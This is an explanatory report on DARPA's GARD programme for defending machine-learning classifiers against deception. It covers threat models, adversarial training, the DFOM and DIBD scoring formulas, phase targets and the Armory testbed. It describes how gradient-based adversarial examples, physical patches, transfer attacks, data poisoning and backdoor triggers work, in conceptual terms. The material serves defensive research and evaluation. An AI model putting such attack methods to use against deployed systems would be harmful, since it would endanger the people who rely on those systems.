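# DARPA's GARD programme and its milestones for adversarial robustness

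## What was GARD, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) was a research programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the part of the US Department of Defense that funds early-stage technology. It aimed to develop ways to protect machine-learning systems from people who feed them deliberately misleading data. DARPA called for proposals in February 2019, planned for four years of work and wound the programme down in fiscal 2024. It paid research teams in companies and universities to build defences, funded a shared platform for testing them, and set numerical goals for each of the three phases.

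### Adversarial examples, evasion and poisoning

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, called training data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The developers of an image classifier show it many labelled photographs and adjust its internal numbers, or weights, until its labels match the correct ones. The model can be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still mislabel one that somebody has deliberately altered. Such an input is called an adversarial example.

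DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the press release that introduced GARD, gives the example of a stop sign altered in a way that would not confuse a human driver. The model in a self-driving car classifies the altered sign as a 45 mph speed limit, and on a real road the car would accelerate through the junction.

Such errors are easy to produce because of how classifiers work. The model computes a score for each possible label, and every pixel has some influence on every score. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate, for each pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would push the scores towards a wrong answer. (This is called computing a gradient, and developers use nearly the same calculation to train the model.) The attacker changes every pixel slightly in the harmful direction, recalculates and repeats. A colour image of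 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so changes too small for a person to notice can add up to a large change in the scores.

The attacker doesn't need to alter the digital image. Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, described two kinds of attack in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. One adds a noise pattern to the data from a camera or other sensor. The other puts a specially designed sticker, known as an adversarial patch, on a physical object. Turek said the right patch might make a model miss the object or classify a tank as a school bus. A patch is harder to design because it has to keep working as distance, angle and light change, but it gets around any defence that only protects the image file after the camera has taken it.

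The stop sign and the tank are both examples of evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the inputs to a trained model but not the model itself. The programme's solicitation, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), uses the term "inference time attacks", because running a trained model is called inference. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds manipulated examples to the training data, and the model learns the fault when the developers train it. In one type of poisoning attack, called a backdoor, the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a small coloured square in the corner of an image.

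The terms used in press coverage can mislead. Nextgov's *The Pentagon Wants to Stop Enemies From 'Poisoning' AI* (2019) uses "inference attacks" to mean attempts to work out what data developers used to train a model. Those are attacks on privacy, and DARPA left them out of GARD.

### What the attacker knows and what the attacker may change

Nobody can say whether a model is robust without saying against whom. Researchers therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. Some attackers want any error at all; others want a particular one, such as the speed-limit reading of the stop sign. On knowledge, DARPA distinguished three levels:

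- In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model in full, including its weights, and can calculate the gradient directly.
- In a black-box attack the attacker can only send inputs to the model and observe the outputs. Many small trial changes can still reveal roughly which direction is harmful.
- In a transfer attack, which the solicitation also calls a "blind" attack, the attacker has neither the model nor a way to query it. The usual method is to train a substitute model on similar data, make adversarial examples for the substitute and use them on the real target, since different models often fail on the same inputs.

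DARPA noted that researchers had rarely considered transfer attacks, which it regarded as important for future scenarios. Keeping a model secret does not protect it from an attacker who does not need access to it.

The limit on what an attacker may change has a name too, the perturbation budget. Write x for the original image and δ for the alteration, so that the model receives x + δ. A common budget requires that no single number in δ exceed a small bound ε:

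‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, the attacker may shift every pixel value by up to 8 steps, which people barely notice. Other budgets limit the total change across the image, or allow any change inside one small region. A sticker on a stop sign changes only a few pixels, but by far more than 8 steps each, so a defence that holds within the 8-step budget may do nothing against it.

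### Defences, and what it takes to trust one

The best-known defence in 2019 was adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs. For each batch of training images the developers first run an attack to find the most damaging alteration within the budget, and then adjust the weights so that the model classifies the altered images correctly. In symbols, with θ for the weights, y for the correct label and L for a measure of the model's error, they look for

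min over θ of the average, over all training pairs (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the defender solves the outer minimisation. DARPA called one version of this training "the Madry defense", after the computer scientist Aleksander Madry, and gave it as an example of the baseline that new defences had to beat. In the solicitation, DARPA wrote that the training has the advantage of being aimed at every attack within the budget, whichever algorithm produced it. DARPA also noted that the training is slow, because developers have to run an attack at every step, and that it protects only against the kind of change they chose beforehand.

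Adversarial training is an empirical defence, so the evidence for it comes from the attacks that people have tried against it. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's output. Testing gives an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack, while a proof gives a lower bound. If a model stays 60% accurate under the strongest attack its developers ran, its accuracy under the worst attack within the same limit is at most 60% and could be zero. If a proof certifies the model's correct predictions on 40% of the test images, that accuracy is at least 40%, but only for attacks within the limit the proof covers.

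Much therefore depends on how hard the testers try. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. If the defence blurs each image before classifying it, for instance, the attacker includes the blur in the calculation and searches for an alteration that still fools the classifier after blurring.

DARPA's numerical goals for defences were for measured accuracy, so a team could meet them with an empirical defence, even though the word "Guaranteeing" in the programme's name suggests certificates. DARPA also asked its theorists for "performance bounds" tied to particular threats and resources.

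### DARPA's diagnosis of the field

By early 2019 researchers had proposed dozens of attacks and defences. DARPA described an arms race in which one group would publish a defence and another would publish an improved attack that bypassed it. Attacks also needed less and less knowledge of the target. DARPA wrote that the mood in the field was "increasingly pessimistic", with a growing sense that defences might be much harder to develop than attacks. It cited recent theoretical research suggesting that adversarial attacks on deep neural networks, the layered models behind most modern image recognition, might be inevitable.

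DARPA attributed much of the problem to how researchers built defences. They designed each defence in response to a particular attack, and it then failed against attacks they had not anticipated. The underlying problem was that nobody had a comprehensive theory of which properties of a model or its training data made it vulnerable, so nobody could tell in advance where the blind spots were or whether a given situation was defensible.

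DARPA was also dissatisfied with how researchers tested robustness. They often used simple measures with little relevance to security, and much of the work on images relied on datasets too simple to challenge a large model. The attacks were often unrealistically strong, since they assumed an attacker with unlimited computing resources. Almost everyone worked on still images, while real systems were also starting to process sound, radio signals and lidar (distance measurement by laser).

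This was an unusually gloomy account for an agency to give of a field it was about to fund, and the outlook improved little afterwards. When DARPA (2021) released GARD's testing tools nearly three years later, it observed that developers still often expected a defence to work against a range of attacks, only to find that it failed against minor variations.

Because of this diagnosis, DARPA did not fund defences against one specific attack or methods that only detect an attack without otherwise resisting it. It also excluded work on general robustness to random noise, because an attacker can produce a harmful pattern every time, even if random noise would practically never produce it. An engineer who plans for noise can safely ignore such a pattern.

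GARD also excluded military systems and military datasets. DARPA classed it as basic research into the limits of machine learning, but funded it for a military purpose. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), which supported the agency's funding request to Congress, describes the techniques as essential if the Defense Department is to rely on machine learning "in contested environments".

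### Objectives and organisation

DARPA dates from 1958. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2020) credits DARPA-funded research with contributing to precision-guided missiles, stealth and the internet, and describes an agency culture that accepts risk and tolerates failure. Outside organisations do most of the research. A programme manager defines a problem and publishes a solicitation, and companies, universities and other bodies submit proposals. The teams that win funding, called performers, work in phases, each with goals that help the manager judge progress. DARPA passes useful results to an organisation that can put them into service, a step it calls transition. Turek placed the agency's work "very early in the research pipeline".

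The solicitation gives GARD three objectives, which answer the diagnosis fairly directly:

1. to create a sound theoretical foundation for defensible AI;
2. to develop general defence algorithms that rest on principles;
3. to produce and apply a way of evaluating defences in realistic scenarios, so as to find out which defence is most effective in a given situation with given resources.

A scenario here is a test that specifies the task, dataset, threat model, and limits on both attacker and defender. Hava Siegelmann, the programme manager at the time, compared the broad defence she wanted to the immune system, which "identifies attacks, wins and remembers the attack". In the solicitation, DARPA invited ideas from biology but warned that resemblance to a living system is not evidence of robustness.

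Siegelmann also said in the 2019 press release, "We must ensure ML is safe and incapable of being deceived." The programme's own goals were less demanding, and even the targets for its final phase did not require full recovery from an attack.

DARPA divided the work into two technical areas. Technical Area 1 covered defence, with one branch for theory and another for defence algorithms, which DARPA called "the heart of the GARD program". Technical Area 2 covered the evaluation framework: a software testbed, a library of published attacks, and baseline defences for comparison. DARPA expected to fund several teams in the first area and one in the second. No organisation could win work in both, because it would then have helped test its own defences. A separate Government Evaluator would design and run the tests.

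Every defence team had to work on still images and on audio, video or both. Teams could choose to defend against evasion, poisoning or both. DARPA wanted them to go beyond classification to tasks such as finding an object in a scene and predicting what comes next.

The plan covered 48 months. Each phase had its own targets for the accuracy a defence should restore under attack, and the tests became more complicated with each phase.

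| Phase | Length | Sensors | What the phase added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | One source, such as a single camera or microphone | Classifying objects or sounds; detecting and locating objects |
| 2 | 18 months | Several sensors of one kind, such as multiple cameras | Prediction tasks, combined attacks, backdoors |
| 3 | 18 months | Different kinds together, such as audio with video | Defences that gather further data or adjust themselves during an attack |

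The solicitation calls the self-adjusting defences of Phase 3 "adaptive". They have nothing to do with adaptive attacks beyond the shared adjective.

Teams would meet the evaluators about twice a year, with an informal review near the middle of each phase and the main review towards its end. In the first phase, they had only twelve months to develop a defence and have it evaluated, on image collections that DARPA warned would be at least as large as ImageNet, a standard research set of more than a million labelled photographs.

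### Timeline, people and money

DARPA first announced GARD on 24 January 2019, as MeriTalk reported. It held a meeting for prospective applicants on 6 February, published the solicitation on 12 February and took proposals until 11 April. It told applicants to assume a start date of 1 December 2019 when estimating costs. On that schedule, Phase 1 would have ended in November 2020, Phase 2 in May 2022 and Phase 3 in November 2023, early in the fiscal year in which DARPA planned to close the programme.

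Some accounts give a later starting date. ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024), for example, dates DARPA's announcement of GARD to January 2022. The confusion probably comes from the release of the testing tools in late December 2021, which brought the programme fresh publicity. By then, almost three years had passed since DARPA solicited proposals, and the programme was in its second phase on the planned schedule.

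Siegelmann was the programme manager at the launch. Bruce Draper was leading GARD by December 2021, when he spoke for it at the release of the tools. *GARD* (2022), from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), still listed him as project lead in May 2022.

The chip maker Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led a team on defences. Intel (2020) announced the award in April 2020 and described it as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort with Intel as prime contractor. The team's first task was to improve object detection by checking whether a model's detections are coherent in space, time and meaning. The defence contractor Two Six Technologies, IBM, the non-profit research organisation MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research worked on the evaluation tools.

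The public budget figures cover the beginning and the end of the programme. The budget justification of March 2019 puts GARD at $6.1 million for fiscal 2019 and requests $17.244 million for fiscal 2020, an increase that DARPA attributed to growing work on defences and the first version of the testbed. The request was about 8% of DARPA's budget for mathematics and computer science in basic research, and it was of ordinary size for that part of the agency: a neighbouring programme on common sense in machines was to get $16.8 million. (The entry at one point calls the programme "RAIAD", apparently a leftover from an earlier name.)

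The Pentagon requested $10 million for fiscal 2024, according to DefenseScoop, and nothing for fiscal 2025 because the work was ending. The 2019 document gives spending by programme only up to fiscal 2020, so these figures omit fiscal 2021 to 2023, when GARD did most of its work, and do not give a total. Most are also requests, which can differ from what Congress grants and what an agency spends. The plans for the final year included handing GARD's results to other parts of the Defense Department, and by spring 2024 some of the tools had reached the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

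## How did GARD measure robustness, and what targets did it set?

DARPA scored each GARD defence by how much accuracy it gave back to a model under attack. The solicitation contained the formulas and the target numbers, so teams knew both before they applied. The scores combine four measurements of accuracy, which is the share of test inputs the model gets right:

- N: no attack and no defence
- P: under attack, with no defence
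- B: under attack, with a baseline defence that already exists
- M: under attack, with the new GARD defence

N is normally the highest of the four and P the lowest. N − P measures the damage the attack does.

### The two ratios

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of that damage which the new defence repairs:

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

A DFOM of 0 means the defence made no difference. A DFOM of 1, which DARPA called a perfect defence, means the defended model does as well under attack as the undefended model does when it is not attacked.

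The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares the new defence with the baseline:

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

A DIBD of 1 means that the new defence restores as much accuracy as the baseline defence, and a DIBD of 2 means that it restores twice as much. If the Madry defence was the baseline, its perturbation size was meant to suit the dataset.

DARPA wanted both scores because some scenarios are harder to defend than others. A DFOM of 0.5 might be excellent against a large patch and poor against faint noise. The baseline defence faces the same difficulty as the new one, so DARPA considered DIBD the better score for comparing results across scenarios.

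The solicitation also lists three differences. M − P measures the effectiveness of the new defence and N − P that of the attack. N − M is the accuracy still missing, so a good defence makes it small, although DARPA called it the "net defense effectiveness" and described it as a restoration of accuracy. DARPA warned that it "can be gamed by use of a weak attack and weak defense". Suppose a model is 90% accurate, a weak attack lowers that to 85%, and a weak defence raises it to 86%. N − M is only 4 points, which looks like an almost complete recovery, but the DFOM is 0.2.

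A weak attack can also inflate the DFOM. If the defence in this example reached 89%, it would score 0.8 for restoring four points. DIBD partly corrects for this, because an existing defence will usually handle a weak attack well too. If the baseline reached 88%, even a full recovery to 90% would give a DIBD of only 1.67.

*Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a study of recent defences under black-box attack, uses a simpler measure, the difference M − P, but then has to judge each improvement against the undefended model's score. An improvement of ten points may be good if the undefended model already gets 85% of the attacked images right, but if it gets 40% right, the defence should add at least 25 points. Dividing by the damage, as DARPA did, makes this sliding scale unnecessary.

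*A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graphs* (2020), which covers models that learn from networks of linked items, lists a measure much closer to DARPA's. This "Average Defense Rate" is the fraction by which a defence cuts an attack's success rate. It equals the DFOM if an attack counts as successful only when it turns a correct answer into a wrong one, and if the defence doesn't change accuracy on clean inputs.

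Ratios also do not depend on the unit of measurement. Researchers score speech recognition by word error rate, where lower is better, and object detection by average precision, which combines missed objects and false alarms. With an error rate, every difference in DARPA's formulas changes sign, but this affects both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio stays the same. Evaluators could therefore compare a speech recogniser and an image classifier on one scale.

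### The targets

DARPA set two targets for each type of data in each phase, one for the DFOM and one for the DIBD. A defence had to score above both.

| Phase | DFOM, any type of data | DIBD, images | DIBD, sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 100 |

In Phase 1, a defence had to restore 30% of the lost accuracy and do 30% better than the baseline. By Phase 3, it had to restore 95% against stronger attackers. The DFOM targets are the same for all types of data, but the DIBD targets rise far more steeply for sound and video than for images. DARPA did not explain the difference, but it observed that there was far less research on audio attacks than on image attacks, and that most video methods treated frames as still images. It may therefore have expected the baselines for sound and video to restore very little.

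Publishing such numbers in advance is useful because a team that chooses its measure after seeing its results can usually find one that makes them look good. In 2019, researchers proposing new defences mostly chose their own tests. GARD's teams had to beat a specified kind of rival by a stated margin, on a measure someone else had chosen.

DARPA wrote that it expressed the goals "using the DFOM or DIBD metrics", so it is not quite certain that a team had to meet both numbers in a pair. The natural reading is that it did, since each pair has its own values, but a team could have argued that one was enough.

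The other difficulty is that DARPA's rule for handling chance is ambiguous. DFOM and DIBD vary with the test images sampled, so DARPA wanted evaluators to present the scores as a histogram over many random samples. It also required that the targets "must be in the 90th percentile" of the resulting values for a given attack. On a strict reading, 90% of the samples must beat the target. Taken literally, though, the phrase puts the target near the top of the distribution, so only the best tenth of samples need to reach it. The strict reading fits the stated purpose better, because a rule that allows for chance should not let a few lucky samples meet the target.

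Under either reading, the percentile is taken over inputs, not attacks. The rule therefore guards against an unrepresentative set of images, but not against an attacker who uses a better method than the evaluators did.

DARPA did not treat the two ratios as the whole of robustness, and it listed further measures:

- what the attack needed, such as white-box access, a number of queries or a number of poisoned training samples;
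- errors by a defence that tries to detect attacks, which DARPA divided into over-predicting (Type I), under-predicting (Type II) and errors to do with recovery from targeted attacks (Type III);
- the cost of running the defence, and separately the cost of training it, in computation, time, access and knowledge;
- computational effort, both as a count of operations in the best, average and worst case and as processor hours on standard hardware;
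- energy consumption, which matters where size, weight and power are limited.

None of these had a number. Phase 2 was to require fewer Type II errors and Phase 3 fewer Type III errors, but DARPA did not state how many fewer. It planned to judge each result on all the measures together, with different priorities in different scenarios, and noted that a defence might exceed its target and still need too much computation to be practical. Reviewers therefore had room to accept a defence that missed a target in the table or reject one that met it.

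A later edition of Armory's *Scenarios*, part of the documentation for GARD's testbed, lists the amount of computation a defence requires as a primary metric for image classification and speaker identification, but not for video classification, object detection or speech recognition. According to Armory's *Measurement Overview*, the software can log the processor time that the model and the attack use, as well as task scores for clean and attacked inputs.

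### A worked example

Take an image classifier with N = 90, P = 10 and B = 40, all in per cent. The attack costs it 80 points of accuracy and the baseline restores 30 of them. A new defence reaches M = 72:

DFOM = (72 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 62 / 80 = 0.775

DIBD = (72 − 10) / (40 − 10) = 62 / 30 = 2.07

Both scores are above the Phase 2 targets for images. The same four accuracies would fail Phase 2 for sound or video, because there the DIBD must exceed 10.

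It is also possible to work backwards from the targets for images to the accuracy the defence would need:

| Phase | M needed for the DFOM target | M needed for the DIBD target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 34% | above 49% |
| 2 | above 66% | above 70% |
| 3 | above 86% | above 100% |

The last entry is impossible because even if the defence undid the attack completely and M rose to 90, the DIBD would be 80 / 30 = 2.67, below the Phase 3 target of 3. The DIBD targets for Phases 1 and 2 are attainable but harder to meet than the DFOM targets.

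Whether the defence with M = 72 passes Phase 2 could depend on how the percentile rule is read and on the sample size, which the rule does not set. If we assume for simplicity that only M varies between samples, about 80% of the DIBD scores will lie between 1.87 and 2.26 with 100 images per sample. More than a tenth will fall below 2, so the defence fails the strict reading but passes the lenient one. With 1,000 images per sample, the range narrows to 2.01–2.13, and the defence passes on both readings.

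If the evaluators replace their attack on the new defence with an adaptive one and M falls from 72 to 25, the DFOM drops to 15 / 80 = 0.19 and the DIBD to 15 / 30 = 0.5. The defence is unchanged, but it now misses even the Phase 1 targets and restores half as much as the baseline.

That last comparison is a little unfair because the baseline did not face an adaptive attack. If an attack designed to beat the baseline cut B from 40 to 20, the new defence's DIBD would rise to 15 / 10 = 1.5, which is above the Phase 1 target even though the defence restores less than a fifth of the lost accuracy. A sound comparison needs equal effort against both defences, since a team could raise its DIBD by attacking the baseline harder than its own defence. GARD's use of a separate evaluator reduced that incentive.

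### How the two targets limit each other

The impossible Phase 3 target in the example follows from a general relation between the two scores. DARPA did not state it in the solicitation, but it takes one step of algebra. Write b for the baseline's own DFOM, the share of the damage that the baseline repairs:

b = (B − P) / (N − P)

Dividing the top and bottom of the DIBD formula by N − P gives

DIBD = DFOM / b

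If a defended model is no more accurate under attack than the undefended model is without an attack, then M is at most N, so the DFOM is at most 1 and the DIBD is at most 1 / b. Such a defence can exceed a DIBD target of k only if the baseline restores less than 1 / k of the lost accuracy.

| Phase | Images: baseline must restore less than | Sound and video: baseline must restore less than |
|---|---|---|
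| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 2 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 33% | 1% |

These limits assume a perfect new defence. If the new defence only just reaches a DFOM of 0.95, the baseline must be slightly weaker, below 31.7% for images and 0.95% for sound and video.

So whether a team could meet the Phase 3 targets depended partly on how badly the existing defence did. A charitable reading of the DIBD targets is that they required the final tests to be hard enough for current methods to fail almost completely. Phase 3 was to include white-box attacks, which would push B down towards P. But progress by outside researchers would make the targets harder to meet. If they produced a defence that repaired half the damage and the evaluators adopted it as the baseline, no GARD defence could score above 2. The evaluators would have to keep an outdated baseline for the target to stay within reach.

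M can still exceed N if a team replaces the original model with a more accurate one. Armory's *Scenarios* allowed this. The testbed supplied a trained model for most tests, but performers could use a different architecture. A better classifier could then raise both scores without being any harder to fool. This would not make the image example above achievable, because M would have to exceed 100 and no model can be more than 100% accurate.

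Test size also limits whether a defence can meet the Phase 3 target for sound and video, which is a DIBD above 100. In a test of 100 videos, a new defence can correct at most 100 answers, and the baseline must correct at least one to avoid division by zero. The highest finite DIBD is therefore 100, which doesn't meet the target. Armory's published baseline results for video classification come from tests of 100 videos.

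### How much depends on the attack and the baseline

Armory's baselines mostly used compression rather than the Madry defence. The testbed compressed images as JPEGs before classifying them, and used MP3 compression for speech and video compression for video. Compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, including some of the attacker's alteration. It takes much less computation than adversarial training but is generally a weaker defence.

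On RESISC-45, a collection of overhead photographs, Armory's classifier was 93% accurate on clean images and 6% accurate under an attack that added one fixed noise pattern to every image. JPEG compression, the baseline defence, raised accuracy to 40%, restoring 39% of the lost accuracy. Even a perfect defence would therefore have had a DIBD of 2.56 and failed Phase 3, much as in the invented example.

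The 40% figure may make the baseline look more robust than it is. The developers made the altered images for the undefended model and then tested them on the defended one, so the attack did not account for the compression. The supplement to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) lists this practice among the flaws of DeepSec, an earlier testing platform.

Armory's results for video show how much the DIBD can vary. The model for recognising human actions was 92% accurate on clean videos, but both attacks below reduced its accuracy to 0%. Frame Saliency makes small changes to the frames, while Frame Border puts an adversarial pattern around the edge. The last column gives the DIBD that a perfect defence would get, where M equals N.

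| Attack | Accuracy with video compression | DIBD of a perfect defence |
|---|---|---|
| Frame Saliency, smallest changes | 81% | 1.1 |
| Frame Saliency, medium changes | 47% | 2.0 |
| Frame Saliency, largest changes | 23% | 4.0 |
| Frame Border, 10% of the picture | 3% | 31 |
| Frame Border, 15% of the picture | 1% | 92 |
| Frame Border, 20% of the picture | 0% | undefined |

A defence that undid every attack would miss the Phase 1 target in the top row and come close to the Phase 3 target in the fifth. Most of this variation comes from the denominator. When B is close to P, a change of one or two in the baseline's number of correct answers can double or halve the DIBD.

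The formula fails when the baseline does nothing or makes matters worse. Armory's *So2Sat Multimodal Image Classification Baseline Evaluation* covers a model that combines radar and optical satellite images. The model's accuracy under attack was zero in all six versions of the test, with and without compression, so no DIBD exists. In Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation*, compression lowered the detector's average precision under one patch attack from 0.193 to 0.184. MP3 compression also made speech recognition worse, raising the word error rate under one attack from 0.46 to 0.53 in Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation*.

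If the baseline defence lowers accuracy, the denominator of the DIBD is negative, so helpful defences get negative scores and harmful ones get positive scores. When the attacker put a patch on the RESISC-45 images, the undefended model was 23% accurate and the compression baseline was 21% accurate. A defence that raised accuracy to 60% would have a DIBD of −18.5, while one that lowered it to 15% would have a DIBD of +4, above the Phase 3 target for images. The harmful defence would also have a negative DFOM, −0.11, which is a good reason for requiring both numbers.

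The DFOM does not have this problem, because an attack worth testing makes N − P large. But it describes only one attack at one strength. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) ran 15 attacks on 16 image classifiers, 14 of which had a defence, and found that the ranking of two defences could change with the perturbation budget or the number of attack steps. They concluded that one configuration is a poor basis for calling one defence more robust than another.

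They proposed drawing two curves for each defence, plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget in one and against the attacker's effort in the other. The second curve distinguishes defences that would score the same on a DFOM. A defence that collapses after 100 attack steps resists more than one that collapses after 10, even if both end at zero accuracy. Curves are less convenient as milestones, because a programme manager still has to choose the point at which a team passes. DARPA could have kept its ratios and required them at several perturbation budgets.

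### Accuracy on ordinary inputs

Neither ratio includes the defended model's accuracy on unattacked inputs. N is measured on the undefended model, and M covers only attacked inputs. This matters because defences often reduce a model's performance on unattacked, or "clean", inputs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Dong and colleagues measured clean accuracy of 92.6% for an undefended model, 87.3% for one with the Madry defence and 66.3% for one with a certified defence. The models also differ in design, so the defences may not account for the whole gap. In Armory's satellite test, JPEG compression cut the detector's average precision on clean images from 0.284 to 0.232.

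A high DFOM target limits this harm indirectly. An attack normally lowers accuracy, so a defended model that scores 86% under attack should score at least that on clean inputs. In the worked example, the Phase 3 DFOM target therefore allows clean accuracy to fall about 4 points from the original 90%, while the Phase 2 targets would allow a fall of almost 20.

The defence in that example, with 72% accuracy under attack, would still pass Phase 2 if it lowered accuracy on clean images from 90% to 75%. But if an attacker altered one image in a hundred, the undefended model would get 89.2% of all images right and the defended one only 75%. The defence improves overall accuracy only once the attacker alters nearly one image in five. The model's owner might still want the defence, since an error that an enemy chooses can do far more harm than an ordinary one. Armory reported clean accuracy next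 to accuracy under attack, so GARD's evaluators could see the loss, but DARPA set no limit on it.

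## Which attacks did a defence have to withstand, and who ran the tests?

A defence's score under DARPA's formulas depends on how strong the attack is, so whoever chooses the attacks strongly influences which defences pass. DARPA planned for the attacks to become stronger in each phase.

### The planned tests, phase by phase

In Phase 1, each model would have a single sensor, and the still images would be in ordinary colour. Teams that chose audio also had to defend sound classification and speaker identification, with 20 speakers who shared a language and an accent. Teams that chose video had to identify and locate objects in footage from one camera.

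In Phase 2, models would combine several sensors of one kind, and some images would include depth or infrared measurements as well as colour. Audio teams would also have to defend sound prediction and the transcription of limited-vocabulary speech. DARPA wanted to combine attacks in this phase too. It considered parallel attacks realistic, though it noted that nobody had yet introduced them.

Phase 3 was to combine different kinds of sensor and give the defence more freedom to respond during an attack, for example by taking a second picture of a suspicious road sign from another angle.

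DARPA planned for attackers to become more capable over the same period, with black-box attacks in Phase 2, white-box attacks in Phase 3, and "more attack resources" both times. It named no level of attacker knowledge for Phase 1. By elimination that leaves transfer attacks, although elsewhere in the solicitation DARPA described scenarios with all three levels without tying them to phases.

This order gave the teams time to get a defence working before they faced the hardest tests. But Phase 3 was not to start until month 31, so a team could have spent two and a half years on a defence before learning that an attacker with a copy of the model could break it at once.

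DARPA scheduled reviews for months 6, 12, 18, 24, 29, 36 and 42, before final delivery in month 48. Each phase had to include at least one scenario in the physical world, such as a printed patch in front of a real camera. The others could be purely digital, or could simulate the real world as preparation for physical tests.

Teams were to get "ample notice" of the scenarios. The government would define a set of published attacks at the start and revise it before the evaluations, and DARPA invited the defence teams to help discuss which scenarios and attacks to use. Some notice is reasonable, because a team needs time to prepare for a new kind of data and a defence only makes sense against a stated threat model. But a team that also knows the particular attacks can tune its defence to them, which is how DARPA thought researchers had produced so many fragile defences.

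### The attacks that the evaluators specified

The documentation for Armory, GARD's testbed, suggests that the evaluators were ahead of schedule. White-box attacks were not due until mid-2022, but Armory's scenarios for overhead photographs and speaker identification already listed black-box, white-box and adaptive attacks on the defences in June 2020, which the plan placed in Phase 1.

DARPA had used "black-box" for an attacker who can query the model. In Armory's scenarios, however, the term meant that the attacker prepared the attack on a substitute model, which DARPA called a blind attack. For speaker identification, the testbed supplied one model that worked on raw sound and another that worked on spectrograms (pictures of how the frequencies in a sound change over time), and each served as the substitute for the other.

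The scenario documents also set limits on the attacker. These examples come from the edition of early 2022, except for the last row, which comes from Armory's later edition:

| Test and date | What the attacker could do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead photographs, June 2020 | Add the same noise pattern or patch to every image | Patch at most 25% of the image; noise not obvious at a quick glance |
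| Traffic signs, December 2020 | Add a trigger and a false label to training images | 1–30% of the images in one class |
| Speech recognition, July 2021 | Add noise to a recording | Speech more than 100 times as powerful as the noise |
| Radar and optical satellite images, July 2021 | Put a patch on the data from one of the two sensors | Less than 15% of the image |
| Objects in satellite images, July 2021 | Add a patch | Under 100 × 100 pixels, in images 300 to 500 pixels wide |
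| Simulated street scenes, October 2022 | Put a patch in the scene, altering both colour and depth | The size of a green screen in the scene |

In the tests on overhead photographs and speaker identification, the attacker had to use one pattern for all inputs, to imitate a physical attack prepared in advance. This restriction makes the attack weaker than one tailored to each input. In the video test, the attacker was assumed to have made the clip and could tailor the alteration to it.

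Whoever ran the test was told to "use own judgement" about how much noise could be added to an overhead photograph before a passive observer would notice. There was no numerical limit, although the score depends heavily on the size of the alteration and DARPA had set the Phase 3 pass mark at 0.95.

In the January 2022 version of the street scenes, the attacker could alter only the colour image, so a defence could in principle rely on the depth measurements. By October 2022 the attacker could alter the depth measurements too. Armory's published scenarios leave out other parts of the plan. None combines sound with video, which was DARPA's example for Phase 3, and none lets the defence gather more data.

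The physical-world requirement made adaptive attacks difficult. APRICOT, one of GARD's datasets, contains more than 1,000 photographs of scenes with printed adversarial patches. The light, distance and camera angle are real, but evaluators cannot redesign a patch that is already in the photograph. APRICOT's makers designed the patches against three object detectors. Armory's developers strongly recommended that teams keep one of those detector designs, so that the test would stay as close as possible to a white-box attack.

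A later dataset, DAPRICOT, has photographs with green screens where the patches would be, along with data on the lighting. An evaluator can compute a new patch for each defence and render it into the scene as if it had been printed there. Evaluators could therefore use either a real patch that could not adapt to the defence or an adaptive patch that existed only on a computer. Printing and photographing a new patch for every defence would have made the patches both real and adaptive, but it would have taken much more work.

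Armory's repository contains configuration files for evaluations numbered 1 to 7. DARPA had scheduled seven reviews before final delivery, so the evaluators seem to have kept roughly to the planned two a year.

### Who built the tests and who ran them

DARPA assigned the testing to two parties other than the defence teams. An evaluation contractor, hired through the solicitation, was to build the testbed, implement the baseline defences and supply reference attacks for each scenario. The Government Evaluator, selected separately, was to design the scenarios and run the tests, and could add to the testbed.

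Having a separate team test a defence removes the developers' temptation to go easy on their own work, but it does not ensure that the attacks are strong. An honest, independent evaluator who runs a weak attack will still overstate the defence's robustness.

When DARPA released GARD's tools in December 2021, it credited them to five organisations jointly. Some organisations' contributions are clearer than others'.

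| Organisation | Known contribution |
|---|---|
| Two Six Technologies | Armory, the testbed |
| MITRE | Datasets and scenarios |
| IBM | The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library that supplies many of Armory's attacks |
| Google Research | Tutorials and the Self-Study repository, a set of deliberately weak defences for practice |
| University of Chicago | Not stated |

Two Six was probably the evaluation contractor. That contractor's main task was to build the testbed, and Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry for the software, *ARMORY Adversarial Robustness Evaluation Test Bed*, lists a Two Six account as the owner of the code.

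MITRE probably did some or all of the Government Evaluator's job, since DARPA had assigned the design of scenarios to the evaluator and later credited MITRE with scenarios. MITRE also runs federally funded research centres. DARPA barred such centres from applying for GARD's research awards unless they met special conditions, but it filled the evaluator's role outside that competition.

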